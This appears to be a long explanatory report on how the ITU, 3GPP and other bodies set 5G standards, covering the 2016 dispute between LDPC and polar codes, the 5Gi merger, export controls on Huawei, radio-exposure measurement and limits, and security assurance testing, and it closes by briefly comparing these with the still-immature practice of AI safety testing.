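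At the end of 2021, less than a year after the ITU approved 5Gi, 3GPP announced a plan to merge 5Gi into its own specifications. TSDSI promised to stop updating 5Gi at the ITU, and observers expected the Indian coverage mode to become part of the common standard. El-Moghazi and Whalley call the merger surprising. ITU recognition may have given TSDSI bargaining power, while the operators' opposition gave it a good reason to settle.

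### Whether a powerful candidate could have failed

El-Moghazi and Whalley ask whether DECT-2020 and Nufront struggled because their developers did not know the process well or because the main standards bodies and operators wanted a single global technology, but they do not fully settle the question. They also acknowledge that anyone could submit a candidate and that the evaluators used methods the ITU's members had agreed on beforehand.

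An earlier case shows how commercial interests can enter a technical evaluation. In 2006 the IEEE proposed WiMAX, a rival wireless technology, for the ITU's 3G family. China and Germany objected, and companies including Ericsson, Qualcomm and China Mobile raised technical concerns. El-Moghazi and Whalley suspect that China was partly protecting TD-SCDMA, its own 3G technology, which resembled WiMAX in some respects. The opposition delayed WiMAX, but most participants at a special meeting in August 2007 supported it, and the ITU admitted it that October, although China and Germany still had reservations.

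The 5G evaluation held up a candidate from one of the world's leading telecommunications standards bodies for more than a year, and Nufront's candidate never won approval. But the ITU did not formally reject anyone. It gave a candidate with poor results more time, and Nufront left the process by agreement. One would expect this of a consensus body, since a formal rejection would require its members to agree on a verdict that one of them opposed.

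It is hard to imagine the ITU failing 3GPP's candidate, the most important one, because operators had started to install 3GPP equipment before the ITU approved the technology. If the working party had found a serious fault, those networks would probably have stayed in service while 3GPP corrected its specifications, and many governments might have concluded that the ITU's approval did not matter. The 3GPP technologies did exceed all the requirements, according to El-Moghazi and Whalley. But no candidate in the 5G round had broad industry support and performed badly, so the round cannot show what the ITU would have done with one.

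El-Moghazi and Whalley's broader criticism is that most mobile standardisation now takes place outside the ITU, and that companies seek IMT status largely to gain spectrum. They worry that 3GPP has become an incumbent with little reason to make radical changes, and that newcomers face a steep and costly learning curve at the ITU. They still see value in a single global mobile standard, so they want to reform the process rather than abolish it.

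ITU members found it harder to agree on spectrum, where a decision had clearer losers, than on the test. The ITU approved the 5G technologies in February 2021 but did not approve the plan for arranging transmissions within the new 5G frequency bands until December 2023. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *FCC plans 6G spectrum auctions before IMT 2030 frequencies have been identified* blames the delay largely on Russia, which wanted to protect existing satellite and military services. The blog is critical of the ITU, and its claims about the damage to 5G go further than the evidence it offers. However, the dates alone show that members agreed in 2017 on how well 5G should perform, about six years before they agreed on how to arrange the frequencies, although governments had identified the new bands in 2019.

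### The same method for 6G

The ITU is using the same sequence for 6G, which it calls IMT-2030. The working party completed its vision in June 2023 and planned to finish the requirements and evaluation guidelines in 2026. Developers can submit candidates from February 2027 to February 2029, and the ITU expects to complete the specifications by the end of 2030. Some governments are moving ahead of the ITU. The American communications regulator, for example, plans to complete auctions of 6G spectrum by the end of 2028, before the ITU has decided how to arrange the new bands.

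The draft evaluation guidelines keep the main features of the 5G method. Evaluators will still use simulation, calculation and inspection, and developers must still evaluate their own candidates in full. Outside groups may still check as much or as little as they choose and use their own simulation software. Most of the changes concern what 6G should do. For example, the vision adds artificial intelligence as one of six usage scenarios, so the working party has to decide which AI functions to require and how to evaluate them.

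A proposed interoperability requirement addresses the gap that 5Gi exposed. The European industry association 6G-IA (2025) included it in a June 2025 contribution to the working party, with the details still under discussion. The requirement would have no target value, and evaluators might check it by inspection, which means relying on statements in the proposal. In that form, the developers of another national variant could meet it by describing how their technology would work with everyone else's, without connecting a phone to a foreign network.

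## How companies wrote the 5G specifications in 3GPP

The ITU set requirements for how well 5G had to perform, but they were not detailed enough to build a phone from. 3GPP produces the detailed specifications, down to the order of the bits in a radio message. Most of its members are companies, many of them direct competitors, and they negotiate the text themselves.

### Partners, members and working groups

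3GPP is a joint project, not a legal entity, run by seven regional standards bodies: ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, ARIB and TTC in Japan, TTA in South Korea and TSDSI in India. A company joins one of these bodies and then registers with 3GPP as an "individual member". Under the working procedures of 3GPP (2026), members must commit to contributing to the work and to using the results as far as feasible. Industry associations can join as "market representation partners", which give advice but have no vote on the specifications.

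Technical specification groups, each responsible for a part of the system such as the radio network, approve the documents. Working groups under them do most of the detailed engineering. A coordination group, in which each of the seven partners has one vote, oversees the programme and hears appeals.

3GPP's documents become formal standards only when the regional partners publish them as their own. 3GPP's procedures discourage them from changing the technical content. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), for example, is a 3GPP report with an ETSI cover and number. China, Europe and the United States can therefore each have their own official standard while their phones all work the same way.

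3GPP handles national legal requirements separately. If a country or region has a special regulatory requirement, 3GPP must include it as an option, and the technical groups should not debate whether to accept it. This keeps many policy disputes out of the engineers' meetings. Governments also send people to argue for particular features. For instance, the European Commission has encouraged law enforcement agencies to join the committees on lawful interception of calls.

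Concerns that no government has turned into a requirement have no comparable route into the specifications. Bruno Galmar, a former telecommunications engineer, read 3GPP specifications for his job between 2003 and 2005. In the opinion piece *Achieving Global AI Governance*, he writes that he cannot recall a document assessing social risks such as phone addiction. One engineer's memory is weak evidence, but a body of equipment makers and network operators probably spent little time on the subject.

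### From study to release

Work on a large new feature usually starts with a "study item", in which companies compare possible solutions and write a technical report. A "work item" then produces the specification that manufacturers must follow. At least four members have to support a new work item, and 3GPP expects them to help write the specification. If a work item makes no progress for about six months, the group considers stopping it.

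Members send written proposals to the working groups, often with their own simulation results. Once a specification is stable enough, its text can be changed only through formal "change requests". What the Spec's *The IETF, and reading the record* explains that a working group first "agrees" a change request, and the body with the final say then "approves" it.

3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases. Each release gives chip designers and network operators a fixed version to build while the working groups develop features for the next one. 3GPP studied the new 5G radio in Release 14 and wrote the first 5G specifications in Release 15.

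### A vote held in reserve

3GPP defines consensus as ISO and IEC do. Its groups must try to reach consensus on every issue, and the chair may use informal methods such as a show of hands. If the group still can't agree, the chair can call a vote of the member companies. A proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

In a vote of 100 companies, 30 opponents can therefore defeat a proposal. The rule also works badly for choosing between two rival technologies. The chair must hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each option. If 60 companies want only option A and 40 want only option B, both fail, and the group has to keep negotiating.

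A company without allies can delay a final decision by a few months at most. When a clear majority favours one approach, the chair can declare a "working agreement" and let the work continue. Any opponent can force a vote at the next suitable meeting, but the agreement stands if it wins 71% of the vote. Otherwise, the group must reverse every change based on it.

Companies, not countries, vote in 3GPP, so a large corporation can have several votes through its subsidiaries. In 2024, 3GPP limited each corporate group to 16 votes, and a group's members within the same regional partner to 8. Even with these limits, two allied groups with 16 votes each could block a proposal when 100 votes are cast. A company that joins in person can first vote at its second ordinary meeting, and it loses the right if it misses three in a row. These attendance rules favour companies that can afford to send engineers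 around the world several times a year.

### The dispute over error-correcting codes

In 2016, 3GPP's radio engineers had to decide how 5G would protect messages from noise. A radio link corrupts some bits, so the sender adds extra bits that help the receiver correct the errors. The crudest method is to send every bit three times, so that a receiver that gets 101 treats it as 111. This triples the length of the message, while practical codes give far better protection with fewer extra bits.

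Three families of code were in contention for the data channel, which carries users' web pages and videos:

| Code | Some of its backers in 2016 | Main argument for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDPC (low-density parity-check) | Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia, Intel | Already proven in very fast commercial chips | Might lose efficiency if one chip had to handle many message lengths |
| Turbo | Ericsson, LG, Orange, NEC | Flexible, and already part of 4G phones | Struggled at 5G's highest speeds |
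| Polar | Huawei, China Mobile, Vodafone | Strong results on short messages | No commercial products yet |

By October, the turbo camp was proposing to use LDPC and turbo codes together, with each covering the other's weaknesses. Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish professor, invented polar codes, the newest of the three, in 2009. According to the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering, they were the first practical family of codes to reach the theoretical limit on reliable transmission for a wide range of channels.

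The companies largely agreed on what to compare. AccelerComm, Ericsson and others' *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) lists the criteria, including error rate, speed, delay, chip area and energy use for each message length, and how well a code works when the sender has to retransmit. It does not rank them, so a company that cared most about peak speed and one that cared most about short messages could reasonably choose different codes from the same figures.

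At its August meeting in Gothenburg, the working group decided to choose the data code at its next meeting and to agree there on the observations behind the choice. This was a sensible way to separate the facts from the decision. In Lisbon in October, the group agreed on a list of observations, including that engineers could build polar decoders, although nobody yet sold any and there were "some concerns" about their efficiency. The turbo camp's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (AccelerComm, Ericsson and others, 2016) cited that observation as evidence of a "significant risk". The agreed observations had narrowed the argument, but the polar camp still wanted polar codes.

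The companies disagreed even about some of the measurements. One group wanted to keep 4G's convolutional code for the control channel, which carries the short instructions telling a phone when to transmit and how to read its data. The group reported that this code performed best on messages of 10 to 100 bits. Supporters of polar codes reported a 1.5-decibel advantage at equal complexity, meaning the convolutional code would need about 40% more signal power for the same reliability. Such results depend on the decoder and message lengths each company chooses to simulate.

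Companies also made their case outside the meetings. Two days before the Lisbon meeting opened, Huawei (2016) announced that a field trial of polar codes had reached 27 gigabits per second, and claimed that the codes could serve all three of the ITU's uses for 5G. The trial showed that polar codes could work at high speed, but Huawei ran it and did not compare them with LDPC.

In Lisbon the group chose LDPC for long blocks of data. It left the choice for short blocks to the next meeting, in Reno, Nevada, in November, along with the cutoff for "short", which would fall somewhere between 128 and 1,024 bits. *Huawei 5G and Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020), a reposted article by the journalist Steven Levy, describes a packed evening session on Friday 18 November at which each company presented its test results. An observer named Thelander saw no obvious winner and was certain that Huawei would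 not back down. The LDPC side would not back down either. Thelander thought the two sides could either compromise or fight for six months and delay 5G.

The companies compromised by choosing LDPC codes for the data channel, for both short and long blocks, and polar codes for the mobile broadband control channel. The new radio did not use turbo codes, although phones would still need them to connect to 4G networks. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), published less than two weeks later, called the result "an agreement of sorts".

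The split was possible because engineers could treat data and control messages as separate jobs. Data needs high speed and often comes in long blocks, where LDPC had the better record in real chips. Control messages are short, and the polar camp's best results were on short messages. Engineers on each side could therefore tell their managers that they had won the job their code did best. Using both codes added complexity, since every 5G phone needs decoders for both. It is hard to know whether a single code would have been cheaper overall, but the companies evidently preferred settling on two codes in 2016 to settling on one in the middle of 2017.

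Bargaining also influenced the outcome. ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, had reported that LDPC was easier to implement than either rival and had supported it in Gothenburg, but in Lisbon it signed proposals for polar codes. The phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo also moved toward polar codes. These companies may have had technical reasons, such as the results on short messages, but Levy's article reports that all the Chinese companies were backing polar codes by the Reno meeting. Most Western equipment makers backed LDPC, although some Western companies sided with Huawei.

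The choice later became a question of patriotism in China. China Policy's *global 5G standards* reports that online media attacked Lenovo, a Chinese computer and phone maker, for not supporting Huawei in 2016. Huang Ying, a Lenovo vice president, replied that Lenovo, like many other Chinese firms, had backed LDPC in Gothenburg and Lisbon because it was the more established technology. She said such debates were mainly technical and concerned the interests of companies rather than countries. Lenovo had an obvious motive to say this, but the signatures on the Gothenburg proposals support her claim that many other Chinese firms backed LDPC.

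The compromise has lasted. By June 2017, Qualcomm was advertising its work on both "advanced LDPC and Polar channel coding" in *Less 5G talk, more 5G action on display at MWC Shanghai* (2017). The working group's study of codes for 6G starts from the same pair, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026).

### Releases 15 and 16

The fear of delay in Reno reflected commercial pressure to get 5G on sale. In the first half of 2017, companies persuaded 3GPP to bring forward part of Release 15. Qualcomm wrote that it and "other industry leaders" had led this acceleration. 3GPP finished the early version in Lisbon on 21 December 2017, and 30 operators and manufacturers jointly announced that they could start building products. Telefónica's *Global Mobile Industry Ready to Start Full-Scale Development of 5G NR* (2017) lists AT&T, China Mobile, Ericsson, Huawei, Qualcomm and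 Samsung among the signatories, some of which had fought over the codes 13 months earlier.

3GPP saved time by first specifying a "non-standalone" version of 5G, in which a phone uses the new 5G radio for speed but still relies on a 4G network for basic control. Operators could therefore add 5G equipment to the networks they already had. The specification for a 5G network that works without 4G followed in June 2018.

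Release 15 concentrated on fast mobile broadband, the use with the clearest market. Release 16, which 3GPP completed in mid-2020, added much of what factories and vehicles would need, including better support for ultra-reliable messages and more precise positioning. 3GPP had submitted its technology to the ITU in July 2019, while still working on Release 16. The ITU formally approved it in February 2021, more than three years after the first 5G specification.

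The pandemic forced the standards bodies to work online for most of 2020, and 3GPP postponed Release 17 by six months. The group that maintains the working procedures also had to introduce electronic voting. Its chair, Hayes, writes in *Procedures for the New Age* that members previously had to cast every vote at a physical meeting, either themselves or through a proxy.

### One market and many patents

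In earlier generations, companies that lost an argument over a standard could build a rival system. The 2G standards were incompatible, which prevented many travellers from using their phones abroad and led the ITU to get involved, but its involvement did not produce a single system. El-Moghazi and Whalley recount that the ITU received ten proposals for land-based 3G networks in 1998 and approved five, including the European-backed WCDMA, the American CDMA2000 and China's TD-SCDMA. For 4G it approved two, 3GPP's LTE-Advanced and a successor to WiMAX from the IEEE. Japan submitted both, apparently willing to accept either.

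3GPP's technology has dominated since then. A manufacturer that follows its specifications can sell the same basic phone almost everywhere, and an operator can choose among suppliers. This is why India's own operators resisted its attempt at a variant. By 2016 a company on the losing side had no other market of comparable size to turn to, so it had more to lose from either a defeat or a collapse of the talks. Both risks favour a compromise in which every powerful company gets something.

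A company has even more at stake if it owns a patent on a technique that a specification requires. Nobody can make a compliant phone without using that technique, so the owner can ask every manufacturer for a royalty. Members must follow the patent policy of their regional partner and should declare such patents as early as possible. The partners encourage them to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. 3GPP does not set royalties, so owners and manufacturers have to negotiate what "fair" means.

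LDPC codes are more than 50 years old, and the basic patents on them have expired, according to ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* (2022). Newer LDPC patents are spread among many companies. Patents on polar codes are still in force, and ABI Research found that Huawei held about 23.1% of the granted patents, while Qualcomm had the most applications. These figures come from a simple search of Google Patents, which cannot show which patents a 5G phone needs, so they indicate only roughly who stood to gain.

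Huawei had been working on polar codes since 2010. When the company later gave Arıkan a medal, he said that without its managers and engineers the codes would not have gone from the laboratory to a standard in under ten years. eeNews Europe's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes* also reports Huawei's promise to license its patents on fair terms. Royalties were probably only part of the reason Huawei wanted polar codes in the standard. A company that has spent six years on a technology also has engineers and chip designs that its competitors lack, and it loses most of that advantage if the standard uses something else.

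These incentives lead companies to send hundreds of engineers to write documents that their competitors can read, because the resulting market is worth more to them than a private design. The same incentives give companies a reason to favour techniques they own. 3GPP's main protection against this is that every company's rivals attend the same meetings and bring their own simulations.

### Testing the finished devices

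The ITU evaluated only the design of 5G, so each phone model must be tested separately to check that it follows the specification. RAN5, a 3GPP working group, writes the test cases, but 3GPP does not certify phones. Industry schemes do, chiefly the Global Certification Forum and PTCRB, which was set up by North American operators. The schemes select the tests a device must pass, and laboratories they recognise run them.

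For example, one 3GPP specification contains the acceptance threshold for transmitting power, which limits an ordinary 5G phone to 23 dBm (about 200 milliwatts), with a tolerance of 2 decibels either way in most frequency bands. A separate document contains the test method. The laboratory connects the phone to equipment that imitates a base station, makes the phone transmit at full power and measures the output. Other test cases check whether the phone responds correctly to a sequence of messages, for instance when it moves from one base station to another.

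Such tests cannot catch every problem. One organisation told the American government that standards for information technology often lack the detail needed to make products work together without further adjustment. Competitors therefore meet at "plugfests", where they connect unreleased products to each other in confidence and fix what goes wrong. At these events they share some knowledge about how to make a standard work that never reaches the published text.

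### Export controls and the right to be in the room

The United States nearly made this kind of cooperation impossible for its own companies. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so nobody could send Huawei American technology covered by the export rules without a licence. An engineer who explains a design at a standards meeting may be transferring technology to everyone present, and Huawei's engineers were at nearly all the 5G meetings.

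According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a temporary licence within a week of the listing that let American companies take part in 5G standards work alongside Huawei. In June 2020, shortly before that licence expired, a new rule let companies release some less sensitive technology to Huawei in recognised standards organisations.

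The new rule helped less than the bureau had hoped. It covered Huawei but no other listed company, and firms were unsure which meetings and documents qualified. Some American companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies, and the bodies began to regard the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. A second rule, in September 2022, extended the permission to many other listed companies. It still left out companies that the government had listed under certain other provisions, which accounted for more than 400 new entries. One organisation warned that its lawyers would not let it attend any meeting where a listed company might appear.

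In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security took the simpler course of removing standards work from the export rules, provided the technology belongs to the least sensitive export categories or concerns certain encryption functions. The change also covers work done after a standard is published, when most conformance testing happens. The bureau concluded that losing American influence over standards was a far greater danger to national security than releasing low-level technology to listed companies. In *Department of Commerce Announces Major Update to U.S. Leadership in Global Standards* (2024), it said it would continue to prevent transfers that harmed security.

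Most of the evidence for the damage comes from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules, and the notice gives no figures for the fall in American participation. Still, the bureau had little reason to exaggerate the harm its own regulations had done. American firms kept working on 5G throughout, so the restrictions made cooperation slower and legally riskier but did not end it.

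The 2024 exemption applies only if the standards body has published the standard or intends to. Companies that compared technical details in a closed group, with no plan to publish a standard, could still need a licence if a listed company took part.

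## Where the risks of 5G were disputed

Governments and the public argued far less about 5G's error-correcting codes than about how much radio energy a phone may deliver to its user's head and whether a country should let a Chinese company build its network. The ITU's requirements and 3GPP's radio specifications settled neither question. Specialists handled both separately from the radio design, and in each case they agreed on tests while governments continued to disagree about what to allow.

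### Measuring radio waves near the body

The radio waves that phones emit can heat the body. Below 6 GHz, where most 5G networks operate, the waves penetrate well beneath the skin, so engineers measure the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that each kilogram of tissue absorbs. Some 5G networks also use much higher frequencies for extra speed. Above 6 GHz, the body absorbs the energy near its surface, so engineers measure power density, in watts per square metre of body surface. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) is a group of scientists that recommends exposure limits. According to its *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020), the body absorbs 86% of the power within 8 mm of the surface at 6 GHz, and within 0.2 mm at 300 GHz.

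A joint working group of IEC and IEEE engineers wrote the method for measuring power density close to the body. The full standard, IEC/IEEE's *Assessment of power density of human exposure to radio frequency fields* (2022), builds partly on a technical report that IEC published in 2018. It appeared more than four years after 3GPP's first 5G specification. IEC's national committees voted on the text, and IEEE held its own ballot of interested parties.

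To test a phone, a laboratory works roughly as follows:

1. Measure a reference antenna with a known output to check that the equipment works.
2. Make the phone transmit, and choose the surfaces on which to assess the field, such as the side facing the user's ear. A 5G phone can steer its signal, so the laboratory may use simulations of the antennas to work out which settings to test.
3. Move a small probe through the field and calculate the power density across each surface.
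4. Average the results over a small area, and find the highest average.
5. Scale the result for the phone's other operating modes and channels, and correct for any drift in its output during the test.
6. If the phone has several transmitters working at once, combine their contributions, including any SAR from lower frequencies.

The laboratory must also estimate how far off its result could be. The standard lists 34 sources of error, such as a slightly misplaced probe or reflections inside the laboratory. Engineers use a separate standard, IEC 62232, to measure or calculate the field around a base station, for example to decide how far people must stay from the antennas.

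IEC and IEEE put no exposure limit in the phone standard. Laboratories use it to check a phone against the limit that applies where the manufacturer wants to sell it. The standard also leaves some of the calculation open, since the formula for power density can depend on national rules and the averaging area may be 1 or 4 square centimetres. If a narrow beam puts 40 W/m² on one square centimetre and 4 W/m² on each of the three next to it, the average is 40 W/m² over the smaller area but 13 W/m² over the larger one.

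The 2022 standard measures the power arriving just outside the body, but ICNIRP's basic limit above 6 GHz applies to the power the body absorbs. ICNIRP often accepts the outside measurement as a substitute, but not very close to the antenna, where it is a poor guide to absorption. A draft third part of the standard, from IEEE and IEC, would let laboratories assess absorbed power.

### From a temperature to a limit

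ICNIRP derives its limits mainly from the heat that radio waves produce. It treats a tissue temperature of 41 °C as potentially harmful, so it looked for the exposure that would warm the brain and other internal organs by 2 °C. This takes at least 20 watts per kilogram (W/kg), averaged over six minutes and a 10-gram cube of tissue. ICNIRP divided this figure by 2 for workers and by 10 for the general public, which gives limits of 10 and 2 W/kg for the head and torso.

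The 20 W/kg figure is an estimate of a physical effect, but the divisors are partly a judgement about how much protection people should have, so another committee could accept all of ICNIRP's data and still choose different ones. ICNIRP gave the public a larger margin mainly because people who don't know they are exposed cannot take precautions. For whole-body heating, it divided the threshold by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public. It acknowledged that scientific uncertainty about whole-body exposure had fallen since its 1998 guidelines, which would justify smaller margins, but it kept the old ones because it valued stable limits over small corrections.

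ICNIRP's guidelines are not binding until a government adopts them. Many governments have, but the United States has its own limits. The FCC's *Wireless Devices and Health Concerns* explains that the agency, which regulates American telecommunications, has applied exposure rules to wireless devices since 1996. The rules are based largely on criteria that two American expert bodies published in 1986 and 1992, according to eCFR's *Radiofrequency radiation exposure limits*, the online text of the regulation.

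The main limits for the general public are:

| Part of the body | United States | ICNIRP |
|---|---|---|
| Head and torso, except the outer ear | 1.6 W/kg over 1 gram | 2 W/kg over 10 grams |
| Outer ear | 4 W/kg over 10 grams | 2 W/kg over 10 grams |
| Hands and feet | 4 W/kg over 10 grams | 4 W/kg over 10 grams |
| Whole body | 0.08 W/kg | 0.08 W/kg |

Suppose a phone transmitting at constant power puts 3 W/kg into its user's outer ear, averaged over 10 grams. It would pass in the United States, where the regulation treats the outer ear like a hand or foot, but fail in a country that applies ICNIRP's guidelines, which count the ear as part of the head.

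A phone can also exceed the American limit while meeting ICNIRP's, for example if the most exposed gram of tissue in the head absorbs 1.8 W/kg and the 10-gram cube around it averages 1.2 W/kg. The American limit is slightly lower, at 1.6 W/kg rather than 2, and averaging over a single gram makes it even harder to meet because nearby tissue that absorbs less cannot bring the average down as much.

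For a base station transmitting at 900 MHz, the American limit for the public is 6 W/m² and ICNIRP's equivalent, which it calls a reference level, is 4.5 W/m². A site that produces 5 W/m² where people stand would meet the American limit, but under ICNIRP's guidelines its operator would have to show that people's bodies absorb less than the basic limits allow.

Some governments set much stricter limits than ICNIRP recommends. For years Italy limited electric field strength to 6 volts per metre in homes and other places where people spend long periods, and it raised the limit to 15 only in 2024. Even the new limit is equivalent to about 6% of the power density that ICNIRP recommends as a reference level above 2 GHz. *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* (2022), a review of such disputes, notes that governments often include political considerations about precaution in their rules.

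IEC and IEEE could agree on a method despite these disputes because it did not require any government to change its limit. A laboratory can scan a phone, calculate both the 1-gram and the 10-gram average from the same data, and compare each with the appropriate limit. This saves manufacturers money, and a strict regulator can accept the same procedure as a lenient one without relaxing its limit.

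### Whether the limits are safe

The dispute over the limits is partly about what should count as evidence. ICNIRP generally accepts that an effect is harmful only if other researchers have confirmed it, the studies are of sufficient quality, and the effect fits current scientific understanding. It considers reports of harm without significant heating but has found none that meet this standard. Critics think it dismisses too many warning signs.

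The evidence on brain tumours in people mostly supports ICNIRP. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, a study of Spanish cancer registries, cites a systematic review that found, with moderate certainty, that mobile phone use likely does not increase the risk of the main types of brain tumour in adults, or of brain tumours in children. In MOBI-Kids, one of the largest studies of young people, researchers compared 899 patients with 1,910 others across 14 countries and found no higher risk among heavier phone users. *A review of potential health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure* notes that people may have misremembered their phone use, so MOBI-Kids cannot rule out a small increase in risk.

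Animal studies have produced more conflicting results. The US National Toxicology Program reported more brain and heart tumours in rats exposed to high levels of phone radiation. Researchers in Japan and Korea then planned a joint study to check the finding. The Japanese team exposed male rats to 4 W/kg over the whole body, 50 times the public limit, for more than 18 hours a day over two years. *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (2026) reports no significant increase in tumours and no DNA damage. This counts against the American result, but the study covered only male rats and one older type of signal at 900 MHz, not 5G's highest frequencies.

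By contrast, *HHS to Study Cellphone Health Risks, as FDA Scrubs Online Safety Claims*, by Jill Erzen for the campaign group Children's Health Defense, reports that an April 2025 review for the World Health Organization (WHO) found "high certainty" evidence of cancer in animals, and presents this as undercutting official reassurance. The review came out before the Japanese results. The WHO's cancer agency has classed radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" since 2011, and its advisers recommended a new evaluation in 2019 and again in 2024. According to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, which argues for tighter regulation, the agency had not announced a date for that evaluation by late 2025.

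The researchers also disagree about how to review the literature. Lin's *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (2025) criticises the WHO's recent reviews for leaving out relevant work. It cites a bibliography of 367 papers on oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, and 89% of them reported a significant effect. A 2026 commentary, *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure*, replies that the reviews did not dismiss such effects but found many of the studies too poor to support a confident conclusion. This is a fair answer to the 89% figure, because counting positive papers gives weak experiments as much weight as strong ones. But poor studies also leave uncertainty about effects that nobody has tested well.

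If the critics are right that radio waves can cause harm without heating tissue, the measurement standards might need to change along with the limits, because they are partly based on the assumption that heating is the effect to guard against. Engineers average exposure over several minutes and several grams of tissue because heat takes time to build up and spreads. An effect that depended on the pattern of pulses, or on total exposure over many years, would need to be measured differently.

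In the United States the dispute has become more political. A federal appeals court found in 2021 that the FCC had not adequately explained how its limits protect children, though it did not find the limits unsafe. Five years later the FCC still had not responded, according to the campaigner Theodora Scarato, who calls the delay unacceptable in *RFK Jr.’s Health Department to Study Cell Phone Radiation Risk to Children*. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former chairman of Children's Health Defense, confirmed a new study of the risks. The department's Food and Drug Administration had removed web pages that described phones as safe, while the FCC kept its position that no evidence establishes a causal link with illness. Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026) quotes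 Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, who doubted that courts would uphold costly new health rules for the industry. In September, HHS (2026) asked the public and experts for evidence. Two parts of the government thus disagree publicly about the risk, and their disagreement does not depend on a new measurement standard.

### Security tests for network equipment

A flaw in a base station or in a network's core software could let spies intercept calls or saboteurs shut down service. To help operators check the equipment they buy, 3GPP's security group wrote a set of "security assurance specifications". One is a general catalogue of tests, and others cover particular products, such as 5G base stations. For each test, the group describes the requirement, the steps to follow, the expected result and the evidence to keep.

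A basic test looks for hidden ways into the equipment. Network equipment accepts connections through numbered "ports", and the manufacturer must list the ones it has left open. The tester tries every port, and the product fails if an unlisted one responds. In another test, the tester sends malformed messages to see whether the equipment crashes. A test specific to base stations checks whether the station discards control messages that lack a valid security code, as forged messages would.

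These documents contain pass conditions as well as methods, unlike the standard for measuring exposure. Agreement was probably easier because no manufacturer wants to argue publicly for undocumented ports or for accepting forged messages. A company might have to do some engineering work to meet a stricter condition, but it would not lose the market.

In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile industry's association, built an audit scheme around the tests. It represents nearly 800 operators and more than 300 other companies, according to the European Commission. Under its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), auditors first examine how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products, including how it controls changes to its software and fixes vulnerabilities. An accredited laboratory then runs 3GPP's tests on a particular product. Operators read the reports and decide whether the results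 are good enough. The GSMA does not certify the product as secure.

Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE took part. Huawei announced in 2020 that its 5G base stations had passed, and presented this as independent proof that they were secure.

### Why governments excluded Huawei anyway

Australia effectively barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, before NESAS existed. Its government warned operators against suppliers that a foreign government could direct in ways that conflicted with Australian law. It did not name Huawei or ZTE, but both fitted the description. In 2020 Sweden excluded them from its 5G networks, and the FCC barred American operators from spending federal subsidies on their equipment. The FCC stopped approving new models of that equipment in 2022. Huawei and ZTE equipment passed the industry's tests, but this did not persuade any of these governments to lift their restrictions.

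Critics of Huawei worried about what the Chinese state could make a Chinese company do. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Huawei replied that the law did not oblige it to put back doors in its equipment, that nobody had asked it to and that it would refuse if asked. Laboratory tests on a base station cannot establish whether Huawei would refuse, because that depends on how its managers would behave under pressure in a crisis.

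Even a perfect test would give limited protection. The laboratory examines one version of the software, but the manufacturer supplies updates for years afterwards. A company acting under orders could submit a clean version and send a harmful update later, or leave in a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake. It could also stop supplying parts and repairs during a conflict, which would damage a network without any hidden code.

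Britain tried a much deeper inspection than NESAS. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre examined the company's source code under the supervision of British security officials. In 2019 the board overseeing the centre reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the code they read matched the software running in British networks. They found weaknesses that any skilled attacker might use, but they could not determine whether Huawei would help the Chinese government.

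In January 2020 the British government classed Huawei as a "high-risk vendor" but allowed it to supply up to 35% of the outer part of the 5G network. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government said it reversed its decision because new American export controls would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and British officials did not expect to be able to vouch for the security of those chips. Pressure from Washington and from members of the governing party probably contributed.

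Huawei and the Chinese government called such exclusions political and protectionist. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the United States was in a trade conflict with China, and neither the American nor the Australian government published proof of a deliberate back door in Huawei's 5G equipment when it acted. But the governments' argument did not depend on such proof, because they were deciding whether to rely for decades on a supplier that a rival state might one day control. Many thought the possible damage too great even if nobody had yet done anything wrong. Other governments kept buying from Huawei, often because its equipment was cheaper or already in their networks.

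European policy treated technical testing and trust in suppliers as separate matters. The EU's 2020 "toolbox" for 5G security called on governments to implement 5G standards, as the European Commission notes, but it also asked them to assess each supplier's exposure to foreign interference and restrict those they considered high-risk. That assessment would have been hard to turn into an international standard. China or Huawei has a vote in the main bodies that might have written one, so a document that treated Chinese law as a security defect would have met sustained opposition.

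Germany applied both testing and supplier restrictions to the same equipment. In 2022 its cybersecurity agency created a national certificate, based on NESAS, that let manufacturers prove their products met the tests. In 2024 operators agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the 5G network by the end of 2029.

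## What a standard for AI safety tests would have to fix

AI safety testers have no written procedure as complete as the one laboratories follow to measure a phone's radio emissions, which runs from checking the probe to correcting the final figure. SC 42 is drafting ISO/IEC 42119-8, on AI testing, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

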